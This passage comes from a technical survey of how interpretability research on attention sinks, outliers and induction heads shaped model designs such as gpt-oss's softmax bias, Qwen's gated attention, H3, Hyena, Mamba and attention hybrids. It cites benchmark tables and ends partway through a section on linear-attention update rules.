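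Clipped softmax made OPT worse, and Bondarenko and colleagues couldn't explain why. Gated attention helped in every case, although the largest model's perplexity still more than doubled after rounding. The researchers studied the attention heads first and derived both designs from what they found.

### The learned bias in gpt-oss

OpenAI used a simpler remedy in gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Each attention head has a learned bias in the denominator of its softmax. In the model card, OpenAI compares the bias to off-by-one attention, the proposal from Miller's essay, and to attention sinks. If $b$ is the bias, the share of token $j$ becomes

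$$\text{share}_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a head assigns a score of 0 to each of three tokens. Ordinary softmax gives each token one third of the attention, and the head adds the average of three irrelevant values to the residual stream. With a bias of 4, the denominator grows from 3 to about 57.6, and each token gets about 0.017. Roughly 95% of the attention is then assigned to no token. The head can still respond to a good match, because a token with a score of 8 would receive about 98% of the attention.

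Miller's formula is the special case $b = 0$, and the model of Xiao and colleagues still used the first tokens as sinks with it. The fixed 1 it adds to the denominator may be too small, since a head must push every real score well below zero before most of its attention disappears. A learned bias lets training set the size of this term for each head.

In gpt-oss, the bias seems to have replaced the sinks. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared gpt-oss with three other open models on the same texts. In gpt-oss, the first token did not draw unusual attention and had no massive activations, although outlier features remained. This agrees with earlier experiments by Sun, Chen and colleagues, who removed massive activations by adding explicit biases to the attention layer.

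The gpt-oss bias is among the better-documented cases of interpretability research influencing a model's design. The research on sinks came first, the designers refer to it, and the design is in a widely available model. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparison with an otherwise identical model that lacks the bias. The nearest evidence is a test by Gu and colleagues, in which a learned key removed sinks but lowered the loss by only 0.01.

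### The Qwen team's gated attention

Alibaba's Qwen team ran a much larger test of gates, comparing more than 30 variants in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Most were mixture-of-experts models, which contain many feed-forward blocks but use only a few for each token. These models had 15 billion parameters, with about 2.5 billion active at a time. The team also trained ordinary ("dense") models with 1.7 billion parameters. All of the training data came from a set of 3.5 trillion tokens.

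Their gate has the form

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

where $X$ holds the token vectors that enter the attention layer, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix and $Y$ is the quantity to be gated. The team tried gates on the queries, the keys, the values, the output of each head, and the final output of the whole layer. The best choice was the output of each head, just before the matrix $W_O$ that writes it to the residual stream. Gates on the queries, the keys or the final output hardly helped.

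| 15-billion-parameter model, 400 billion training tokens | Perplexity | Attention to the first token | Largest activation (average over layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Gate on head output, one per coordinate | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| Gate on head output, one per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Gate on the values | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Gate on head output that doesn't depend on the input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
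| Gate on head output that can't go below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

The best gate added 201 million parameters, so the team also tested giving the ungated model extra capacity. Increasing the query heads from 32 to 48 added just as many parameters but lowered the perplexity only to 5.953. The gate with one number per head needed only 1.6 million parameters and was almost as good as the best one. The best gate raised accuracy on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, from 58.8% to 60.8%. The added computation slowed the models by less than 2%.

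The gains were smaller in the dense models, where the team narrowed the feed-forward blocks to keep the parameter count equal. After 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity was 6.130 with the gate and 6.180 without it. The gate also nearly eliminated loss spikes, the sudden jumps in training loss that can ruin a long run, and allowed training at higher learning rates. In one comparison of 48-layer models trained on 1 trillion tokens, the ungated model had a perplexity of 7.363 at its usual learning rate and failed to converge at a rate about 1.5 times as high. The gated model had perplexities of 7.101 and 7.078 at the same two rates.

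The largest difference was on long texts. The team trained the dense models further on texts of 32,000 tokens, then extended their context limit to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which adjusts the position encoding without more training. They measured accuracy on RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and reasoning over long contexts.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
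|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, before stretching | 88.9 | 79.5 | – | – |
| Gate, before stretching | 90.6 | 79.8 | – | – |
| No gate, after stretching | 82.9 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 31.7 |
| Gate, after stretching | 88.1 | 72.9 | 66.6 | 58.8 |

The two models did almost equally well within the length they were trained on, so sinks evidently don't hurt a model there. Qiu, Wang and colleagues hypothesize that an ungated model depends on sinks to balance its attention and that the sinks adapt badly when YaRN changes the positions, but they say they have no rigorous theory for this.

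### Whether the sink research led to the gate

The Qwen team's paper begins with gating, which neural networks have used since the 1990s, and doesn't present the gate as a response to attention sinks. While studying SwitchHead, which chooses between several versions of an attention head, the researchers reduced the choice to a single version and found that much of the improvement remained. That improvement seemed to come from the gate alone, so they set out to isolate its effect. They examined attention sinks only afterwards, to explain why the best gate worked.

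Their results also suggest that removing sinks wasn't the main source of the improvement in perplexity. The gate that couldn't go below 0.5 achieved nearly half of the improvement, even though the first token still received 45.1% of the attention, about the same as without a gate. The gate on the values achieved more than three quarters of the improvement, with the first token still receiving 29.7% of the attention.

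Qiu, Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for this part. A head's value and output matrices have nothing nonlinear between them, so they amount to a single matrix of limited rank, which restricts what the head can compute. A gate between them removes this restriction. This explains why gates placed after the output matrix failed. Normalizing each head's output, which also adds a nonlinear step but almost no parameters, lowered perplexity to 5.847.

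The sink analysis at least partly explained the Qwen gate but probably didn't guide its design, which came from experiments with architectures. The Qwen team knew of the Qualcomm work and names it as the closest to its own. Qualcomm's earlier gate has nearly the same design and did come from studying what attention heads do. The Forgetting Transformer also put a gate on the output of softmax attention. Engineers would very likely have found the gate without any knowledge of sinks, but the analysis added a reason to expect benefits beyond perplexity, such as easier quantization.

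Alibaba soon adopted the gate in a released model, Qwen3-Next, according to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026). Qiu, Huang and colleagues, also largely from the Qwen team, measured a largest activation of 38.5 in that model, compared with more than 1,000 in the ungated Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-Next still had attention sinks, but they were weaker than those of the other models. In January 2026 the team was still building on the gate, using it as the baseline in experiments with new mixture-of-experts models that follow the Qwen3-Next design. Those experiments don't show which of the team's later released models have the gate.

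Kim and colleagues also examined how the gate weakens sinks. When many tokens attend to the same one, their outputs share a common component. In a gated Qwen model with 1 billion parameters, the components most closely aligned with sinks kept 74% of their standardised variance after the gate, while weakly aligned ones kept 94.5%. Averaging the gates across coordinates mostly removed this difference. But selectively shrinking sink-aligned components can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen team's gate with a single number per head also nearly eliminated sinks. The rest of the effect may come from training, since a closed gate also blocks the gradients that would otherwise accumulate on the first token.

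### Are outliers essential?

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that gates removed sinks and massive activations without increasing perplexity. Qiu, Huang and colleagues, by contrast, claim in their paper's title that "outlier-driven rescaling" is essential for training.

Rescaling means that a large value changes the size of all the other values when a normalization step follows. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, all equal to 1 except for one that is 640. Normalization divides each coordinate by the root mean square, which is about 10, so the ordinary coordinates shrink to about 0.1. The model can therefore shrink or enlarge the ordinary coordinates by raising or lowering the outlier. The outlier itself contributes little afterwards. In one model, the learned scale that follows normalization was close to 1 for most coordinates and as low as 0.004 for the outlier. A sink token works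 the same way in attention, where it takes a large share of the attention weight and adds a very small value.

They tested the claim on models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 120 billion tokens. The ordinary model had a final loss of 1.964. When they capped activations at 100, training diverged. A cap of 1,000 led to frequent loss spikes and a final loss of 1.970. They then replaced normalization with dynamic tanh, a function that squashes each coordinate separately, so an outlier can't affect the others. That model trained only at a much lower learning rate and had a final loss of 2.216.

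With gated attention, however, a cap of only 10 made little difference. The model ended at 1.960, compared with 1.957 without a cap. The dynamic tanh model improved to 1.969 with gates in both the attention layer and the squashing step. Qiu, Huang and colleagues thus found the rescaling essential. Outliers provide it in an ordinary transformer, but gates can provide it instead. On this reading, their results agree with those of Sun, Canziani and colleagues.

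The two groups' results conflict on dynamic tanh. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with it and got a perplexity of 10.0, slightly better than the 10.1 of their ordinary model. In the Qwen experiments, dynamic tanh raised the loss by 0.25, which raises perplexity by about 29%. The Qwen team trained its ordinary model at a learning rate of 0.0043, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained theirs at 0.0003. Rescaling may matter mainly when the learning rate is high enough to make training unstable, but neither group tested this.

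The Qwen team then designed another gate, which, unlike the attention gate, followed from a finding about the model's internals. Since the gate in the attention layer had reduced sinks, the researchers reasoned that a gate after each normalization step should reduce the remaining outlier features. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24 billion parameters, which already had gated attention, the extra gate raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8. With weights and activations rounded to 4 bits, the average was 50.9 without the extra gate and 53.4 with it. The gate slowed this model by less than 3%. The researchers say they still don't know why a network needs to rescale its vectors.

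## Induction heads and the design of H3, Hyena and Mamba

The gate in Qwen3-Next and the bias in gpt-oss modify the attention layer. H3, Hyena and Mamba are among the best-known attempts to replace it with a layer that doesn't need a KV cache. The papers introducing them all cite research on induction heads, so they are the most prominent candidates for architectures influenced by mechanistic interpretability, rather than by simpler measurements like those behind LLM.int8() and StreamingLLM.

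### How an induction head works

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, took apart very small Transformers that had only attention layers. In models with two layers, but not in those with one, they found pairs of heads that work together to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose the text so far is "blue fox jar blue":

1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector for "fox" now also contains the information that "blue" came before it.
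2. At the second "blue", a head in the second layer produces a query that matches any token whose predecessor was "blue".
3. The key of "fox" fits this query, so the head gives "fox" most of its attention.
4. The head copies "fox" into the residual stream at the current position, which makes "fox" the likely next token.

The induction head is in the second layer and uses the first head's output, so the circuit needs at least two layers. The circuit compares tokens with each other rather than storing a list of word pairs, so it works on sequences that never occurred in training.

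Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into a definition that also applies to large models. They give a model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. An induction head is any head that, during the repeat, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and makes the model more likely to predict that token next (copying).

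### The evidence on in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text, such as a few worked examples in a prompt, without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token of a text, because a model that uses its context well should predict later tokens better. They followed 34 Transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times.

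Early in training, models with more than one layer went through a short phase in which induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. When researchers changed the architecture in ways that affected whether or when the heads could form, the improvement changed accordingly. In small models, ablating the heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of any size, but called their evidence "preliminary and indirect". For large models, it was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an ablation experiment. With all induction heads disabled, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen other heads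 made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. These models are still small, and induction heads should matter most on artificial sequences, so it remains open whether they account for most in-context learning in models of any size.

### H3's induction test

A state space model reads a text one token at a time and keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state. In its simplest form, it updates the state $x$ and produces the output $y$ from each input $u$ with four learned matrices:

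$$x_i = A\,x_{i-1} + B\,u_i, \qquad y_i = C\,x_i + D\,u_i$$

The model needs only the latest state to generate the next token, so the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. Training on long texts also takes less computation, because the whole calculation can run as one long convolution, and the work this requires grows almost linearly with length. In 2022, however, these models were clearly worse than Transformers at language.

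Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two small tests. In the induction test, a marker appears in the middle of a sequence and again at the end, as in "a b c d e # f g h … x y z #", and the model has to output the token that followed the first marker, here f. In the associative recall test, the sequence is a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and the model has to output that key's value. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the correct answer is 2.

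The table shows the accuracy of two-layer models, in percent. S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state space models.

| Model | Induction | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues inferred that the older models couldn't remember the token that came after a particular event or compare tokens at different places in the sequence. Attention does both by comparing queries with keys and copying the values whose keys match.

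### How the H3 layer solves associative recall

The H3 layer adds these two abilities to a state space model. Like attention, it computes $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from each token's vector, but it combines them differently:

$$\text{output} = Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

$\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}$ is a state space model that delays its input, here by one token. $\text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}$ can keep a running total of everything it receives, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Fu and colleagues give a hand-built solution in which each key has its own head. The table shows how the head for key a processes their example, with each value written as a plain number instead of the binary code used in the actual construction.

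| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K$: 1 if this token is a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shifted $K$: 1 if the previous token was a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted $K$ times $V$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $Q$: 1 if this token is a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
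| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first multiplication lets only the token after a into memory, and the second outputs it when a appears again. The heads for c, b and d store 4, 3 and 1 in the same way, but their $Q$ is 0 at the last token, so they output 0.

The shift does the same job as the first head in the induction circuit, which gives each token information about the token before it. Fu and colleagues sketch how two attention layers would solve the same task, inspired by the construction by Olsson and colleagues, and note that the first layer approximates a shift. They also write that research on the mechanisms inside Transformers "informed the design of H3" and their choice of tests. But the layer's overall form comes from linear attention, an older approximation of attention that takes less compute and, like H3, keeps a running total of keys multiplied by values.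 Fu and colleagues compare H3's multiplications to the gates in recurrent networks such as the LSTM.

### H3's results on text

Fu and colleagues trained 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text, all with the same settings.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
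| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap between state space models and the Transformer. This controlled comparison supports the idea that the missing abilities mattered for real text. However, the tests didn't fully predict perplexity, since S4D did better than Gated State Spaces on both tests but had a higher perplexity.

The headline result, from the hybrid model, is weaker evidence for the H3 layer. With two attention layers, the older Gated State Spaces model also beat the Transformer and came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid. The two attention layers were probably enough to form induction heads, so it no longer mattered much whether the other layers could perform the same function.

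Pure H3 also had weaknesses that its perplexity didn't show. On SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, the 125-million-parameter model averaged 40.4% without examples in the prompt, while GPT-Neo, an open Transformer of the same size, averaged 50.8%. The H3 hybrid, which still contained attention, did best at 53.9%. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters was also faster than a similar Transformer, generating 1,240 tokens per second compared with 520 when prompts were 1,536 tokens long.

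### Hyena and its design benchmarks

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, tried to do without attention entirely. Two of them, Daniel Fu and Tri Dao, had led the work on H3. Hyena generalises H3 by alternating two operations as many times as the designer likes:

$$z^1_t = v_t, \qquad z^{n+1}_t = x^n_t \cdot (h^n * z^n)_t$$

Here $v$ and $x^1, x^2, \ldots$ are projections of the token vectors, as $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are in attention. The convolution $h^n * z^n$ mixes in earlier tokens with weights that depend only on their distance from the current token, and multiplying by $x^n_t$ makes the result depend on the current token. H3 is the version with two rounds and state space models as the filters $h$, and Gated State Spaces is the version with one round. Hyena instead generates the filters with a small neural network, so they can be as long as the text without needing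 more parameters.

Hyena's designers made heavier use of synthetic tests than Fu and colleagues had. They wrote that their tasks were "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and called them mechanistic design benchmarks. The tasks included associative recall, counting, finding the most frequent token and simple arithmetic. To choose Hyena's filters, they compared six kinds on associative recall while increasing the vocabulary size and sequence length. Filters generated by neural networks did best.

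Such a test takes much less compute than training a language model with each candidate. Poli and colleagues report that models ranked in the same order by overall score on the synthetic tasks as by performance on The Pile, a large text collection. If that holds generally, designers have a practical reason to use the tests, whatever they think of the theory behind them.

On associative recall with 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2%, H3 0.6% and RWKV, another attention-free model, 2.3%. A Transformer scored 32.4% at 30,000 tokens and ran out of memory at 131,000. Attention solves the short version perfectly, so the Transformer's low score is probably due to the difficulty of training on such long sequences.

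After training on 15 billion tokens of The Pile, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters nearly matched a GPT model of the same size, with a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1, and used about 18% less computation. The Hyena layer was 100 times as fast as a well-optimised attention layer on texts of 64,000 tokens, but slower on texts shorter than roughly 4,000 tokens.

### Mamba and selection

Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023) is the most successful of the three designs. Albert Gu had pioneered state space models for deep learning, and Tri Dao had worked on both H3 and Hyena. They argued that older state space models have a more basic fault, in that they treat every token the same way. The matrices $A$ and $B$ are fixed, so the model can't selectively ignore filler words or retain names.

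In Mamba, several of these parameters depend on the current token, which Gu and Dao call selection. In the simplest case, the update becomes

$$g_t = \sigma(\text{Linear}(x_t)), \qquad h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

where $x_t$ is now the input, $h_t$ is the state and $g_t$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $g_t$ is close to 0, the model skips the token and the state stays as it was. If it is close to 1, the token replaces the state.

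Gu and Dao motivate selection with two tests. In one, selective copying, the model has to memorise 16 tokens scattered at random among filler tokens in a sequence of 4,096. They combined three overall architectures with different inner layers to see which part mattered.

| Overall architecture | Inner layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No gates | S4 (an older state space layer) | 18.3% |
| No gates | Selective | 97.0% |
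| H3 | S4 | 57.0% |
| H3 | Hyena | 30.1% |
| H3 | Selective | 99.7% |
| Mamba | S4 | 56.4% |
| Mamba | Selective (standard Mamba) | 99.8% |

Selection clearly made the difference. The result also contradicts the H3 and Hyena designers' explanation that multiplying by projections of the input makes a model sensitive to content. Gu and Dao object that such multiplications act at each position separately, so they can't change how the model handles the varying distances between relevant tokens.

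The other test is for induction. A model that has seen "Harry Potter" should predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Random guessing would get about 6% right.

| Model | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (best position encoding) | 100% | 99.6% | 67.6% | 7.8% | Out of memory |
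| H3 | 100% | 80.9% | 39.5% | 5.9% | 7.4% |
| Hyena | 100% | 100% | 44.1% | 7.0% | 9.8% |
| Mamba | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

H3 and Hyena already passed this test at the training length, so it can't have exposed a weakness in them at that length. Mamba's advantage was that it still worked on texts 4,000 times longer. The test is also an easy form of recall, because the model only has to remember one relevant token. If a long enough passage appears twice, Mamba can't reproduce it perfectly because its fixed-size state fills up, whereas a Transformer can look up every token in its cache.

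Mamba also did well on real text. With 2.8 billion parameters, it had a perplexity of 6.22 on The Pile, lower than the 6.73 of Pythia, an open Transformer, at the same size and the 6.51 of a Pythia model more than twice as large. All three were trained on the same data. Among smaller models, up to about 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba matched Transformers built with a stronger, more modern recipe than Pythia's.

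Orgad and colleagues' claim that induction heads directly influenced Mamba is partly right. Gu and Dao write that they built on "intuition based on important synthetic tasks such as selective copy and induction heads". But on sequences of the length used in training, the test that separated Mamba from its predecessors was selective copying, which has a different history from induction heads. It is a harder version of a standard memory test for recurrent networks, and other researchers introduced it in 2019 as the denoising task.

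Mamba's selection mechanism didn't come from interpretability either. Gu and Dao show that the classical gates of recurrent networks are a special case of selection, and they chose the form of their mechanism with that connection in mind. Earlier work had already let one of the parameters vary over time. Speed had held designers back, because a model whose parameters depend on the input can't use the fast convolution. Gu and Dao solved this with an algorithm that keeps the large intermediate results in the chip's fastest memory, and Mamba would have been impractical without it.

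### Hard-coded n-gram heads

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, went more directly from finding to design. They generated random artificial languages, each defined by a small set of rules about which symbol may follow which, and trained ten kinds of model to continue text in a language they had never seen, given 10 to 20 sample strings. Transformers did far better than the rest, including Mamba, H3 and Hyena. Most of the others did worse than simple counting methods unless they had very large amounts of training data.

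Associative recall hardly showed this difference. With 5,000 training examples, every model except S4 learned the task, although harder versions that require recalling several values at once do show differences between the architectures.

Akyürek and colleagues plotted the attention of a Transformer with eight layers and one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token, so each vector came to contain the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then attended to tokens that had followed the same pair earlier. After "nh", for example, it attended to every earlier symbol that had followed "nh". The researchers call this an n-gram head, which is an induction head that matches two tokens instead of one.

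They checked this with two more methods. Probes recovered the frequencies of two- and three-symbol sequences more accurately from Transformers than from the other models. The large Transformer's predictions were also closer to those of a three-symbol counting model (distance 0.21, where 0 means identical) than to the true rules of the language (0.36).

They then built the pattern into a layer:

$$\text{output}_t = W_1 h_t + W_2 \sum_j A_{tj}\, h_j$$

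$W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices and $h_t$ is the vector of token $t$. A fixed rule sets the weights $A_{tj}$, which are equal for all earlier tokens $j$ that follow a copy of the latest $n$ tokens and zero for all others. The layer also suits models like Mamba because it doesn't need a full cache. Software can store the earlier sequences in a compact search tree instead.

Inserting the layer between the existing layers of models with 340 million parameters lowered perplexity on SlimPajama, a dataset of ordinary text, by up to 1.14 points, or 6.7%. The Transformer improved most, which is surprising because Transformers can learn such heads themselves. Perhaps a built-in head does a job that would otherwise take several layers.

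Akyürek and colleagues first found the heads, then wrote down what they compute and added that computation to other models, so the order of events is unusually clear. The test was small and doesn't show whether the gain would persist in models hundreds of times larger, which have more capacity to learn the pattern on their own.

### The dispute over credit

AI safety researchers argued about H3 on online forums in 2023. Many had worried that publishing interpretability research would speed up AI progress as well as make AI safer. One post presented H3 and Hyena as real examples of this concern, which had been mostly theoretical. Its writer didn't expect either architecture to become the state of the art, but took them as proof that understanding a system better can also help people build more capable ones.

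Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, replied that H3 shouldn't change many minds. People had credited interpretability with improvements before, but as far as Chan knew, none had contributed to the best models or lasted as models grew. Chan thought the same was true of nearly all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks. Besides attention, the exceptions Chan could think of were residual connections, better position encodings and layer normalization.

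Mamba led Chan to revise this assessment, writing that the earlier argument now felt "substantially weaker" and that this line of work was the strongest case for interpretability having concrete effects on AI capabilities. Chan still gave interpretability only a small share of the credit, because researchers had long studied how models perform toy tasks, and Gu and Dao hadn't used the tests that Olsson and colleagues designed, such as repeating a random sequence.

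Another commenter went further, saying they could imagine state space models reaching the same point without any mechanistic interpretability. They thought "inspired by" wasn't a measurable claim, and that simpler findings such as attention sinks had helped engineers more directly.

The history of the tests supports the sceptics. Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others for associative recall, a task the H3 layer solves. They could in principle have derived the layer from that task without knowing about induction heads.

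The older test, associative recall, would have been a less convincing guide, though. State space models scored 78% and 86% on it, and a designer could have blamed the errors on poor tuning. On the induction test, one of them did barely better than guessing. Olsson and colleagues had also linked induction heads to in-context learning in ordinary language models, which gave designers a reason to think that such a failure would matter for real text. Interpretability seems to have given H3's designers a better diagnosis and a reason to act on it, while most of the architecture's parts came from elsewhere.

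## Associative recall tests and hybrid architectures

H3 solved the associative recall test almost perfectly on short sequences, and Hyena solved it even with 131,000 tokens, but both performed worse than attention on real text. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models from five architectures on The Pile with the same setup. The models had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Those that combine convolutions with gates, as H3 and Hyena do, had perplexities up to 2.1 points higher than attention models of similar size.

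### Where attention was still ahead

To find out where the gap came from, Arora and colleagues split the test tokens into those that complete a pair of neighbouring tokens seen earlier in the same text, such as "Rice" the second time "Tim Rice" appears, and all other tokens. For the first group, they counted only pairs that occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data, because a model can memorize common pairs like "of the". This group made up 6.4% of the text. The table shows perplexity for models with about 360 million parameters.

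| Model | All tokens | Repeated rare pairs | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |
| Convolutions without gates | 13.13 | 13.27 | 13.12 |

RWKV was slightly better than attention on ordinary tokens and much worse on the repeated pairs, where its log-perplexity was 0.66 higher. The pairs made up 6.4% of tokens, so they raised RWKV's average log-perplexity by about 0.04, which is the whole difference between the two models. On average across the models compared, the repeated pairs accounted for 82% of the gap with attention. A Hyena model 20 times as large as a 70-million-parameter attention model still had a higher perplexity on these tokens, 3.43 compared with 2.41.

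The sorting rule misses looser kinds of recall, such as a name that returns in a different form, and it counts repeated pairs as recall even though a model can sometimes guess them without looking back. The result describes what the models predict, not what happens inside them, so it isn't an interpretability finding in the sense used here. But interpretability research helped lead Arora and colleagues to study recall. They cite the work on induction heads by Elhage, Olsson and others as the reason to think that recall predicts in-context learning.

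### Multi-query associative recall

The older synthetic test has a single query at a fixed position and fewer than 50 different tokens. In real text, a model must look up several things at varying positions, with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Arora and colleagues therefore defined a harder task, multi-query associative recall (MQAR). Given a sequence of tokens $x_0, \ldots, x_{N-1}$, for every position $i$ whose token also occurred at an earlier position $j$, the model must output $x_{j+1}$, the token that followed it there.

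In their example, the text begins "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2". Then come the queries A, C, F, E and B, each followed by a slot for the answer. Counting positions from 0:

| Query | Position of the query | Position of the matching key | Correct answer | Steps back to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 12 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| F | 14 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| E | 16 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 18 | 2 | 3 | 15 |

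The last column is what makes the task hard for convolutions.

### Why fixed filters need more width

A convolution and an attention head both add up information from earlier tokens, but they get their weights from different places:

$$\text{convolution: } y_i = \sum_{k} h_k \odot u_{i-k}, \qquad \text{attention: } y_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $u$ holds the token vectors, $v$ the values and $y$ the outputs. The convolution's weight $h_k$ depends only on the distance $k$ and is the same for every text, while the attention share $a_{ij}$ depends on the two tokens involved.

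A convolution needs a large weight at distance 9 to answer query A and at distance 15 to answer query B, and these distances will be different in the next text. The model could reserve some coordinates of its vectors for each distance, but it would then need more coordinates for longer texts. It could also give weight to many distances, but the output would then mix many values together. The hand-built H3 solution avoids this by giving each key its own head, which is practical for four keys but not for thousands.

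An attention head computes its weights anew for every text, so the same head can attend 9 steps back for A and 15 for B. The vectors only have to be wide enough to distinguish the tokens, so the width they need depends on the vocabulary, not the length of the text.

Arora and colleagues proved that attention can solve MQAR with a parameter count that doesn't grow with the length of the text. They also proved that BaseConv, a minimal model that can simulate H3, Hyena and RWKV, can solve it with a parameter count that grows roughly in proportion to the length. Both theorems show only that a solution of a certain size exists, so the evidence that convolutions need wider vectors for longer texts comes mostly from experiments. In two-layer models with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, attention solved the task at every length from 64 to 512 tokens with 64-dimensional vectors. The gated convolutions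 got above 90% accuracy only when their vectors had at least as many dimensions as the text had tokens.

Arora and colleagues found that BaseConv needed almost no extra width for longer texts when it computed its filter from the text, with a spike at the distance of the match. Such filters are hard to build without giving the model access to later tokens, so the team instead used a small amount of attention for language models.

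### Adding a few attention layers

Zoology added three attention layers to BaseConv models, making up at most 10% of all layers. To test whether the models used attention for recall, the paper varied which tokens had access to it.

| Model | Smaller size: all tokens | Smaller size: repeated rare pairs | Larger size: all tokens | Larger size: repeated rare pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 11.01 | 2.16 | 9.44 | 1.98 |
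| BaseConv only | 12.90 | 8.68 | 11.01 | 5.98 |
| Attention at random tokens | 12.13 | 5.33 | 12.94 | 6.17 |
| Attention only at tokens seen before | 11.06 | 2.70 | 9.54 | 2.35 |
| Attention at tokens chosen by a learned rule | 11.06 | 3.20 | 9.59 | 2.61 |
| Attention at all tokens | 9.57 | 2.01 | 8.59 | 1.95 |

Attention at tokens that had occurred before closed 97.4% of the overall gap at the smaller size (1.84 of 1.89 points) and about 94% at the larger size. Placing attention at random did far worse, which is good evidence that recall was the missing ability. The smaller hybrids had about 30% more parameters than the attention model, but the larger ones had about the same number.

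The last row suggests that attention helps with more than recall. With attention at every token in those three layers, the larger hybrid beat the pure attention model by 0.85 points with 18% less computation. Most of this gain came from tokens outside the repeated pairs.

The H3 paper had shown a year earlier that a hybrid with only two attention layers could beat a Transformer. Arora and colleagues explained why so few attention layers help so much.

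### Better update rules for recurrent layers

MQAR soon became a standard test for attention-free layers. In 2024, Mamba-2's designers used a harder version that fills the unused positions with random tokens instead of zeros, as described in *DART* (2026).

Many of these layers build on linear attention, whose running total of keys multiplied by values is a single matrix $S$ of fixed size. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, compare the main ways of updating it:

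$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top \qquad \text{(linear attention)}$$

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top \qquad \text{(forget gate)}$$

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t \big(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t\big)^\top \qquad \text{(delta rule)}$$

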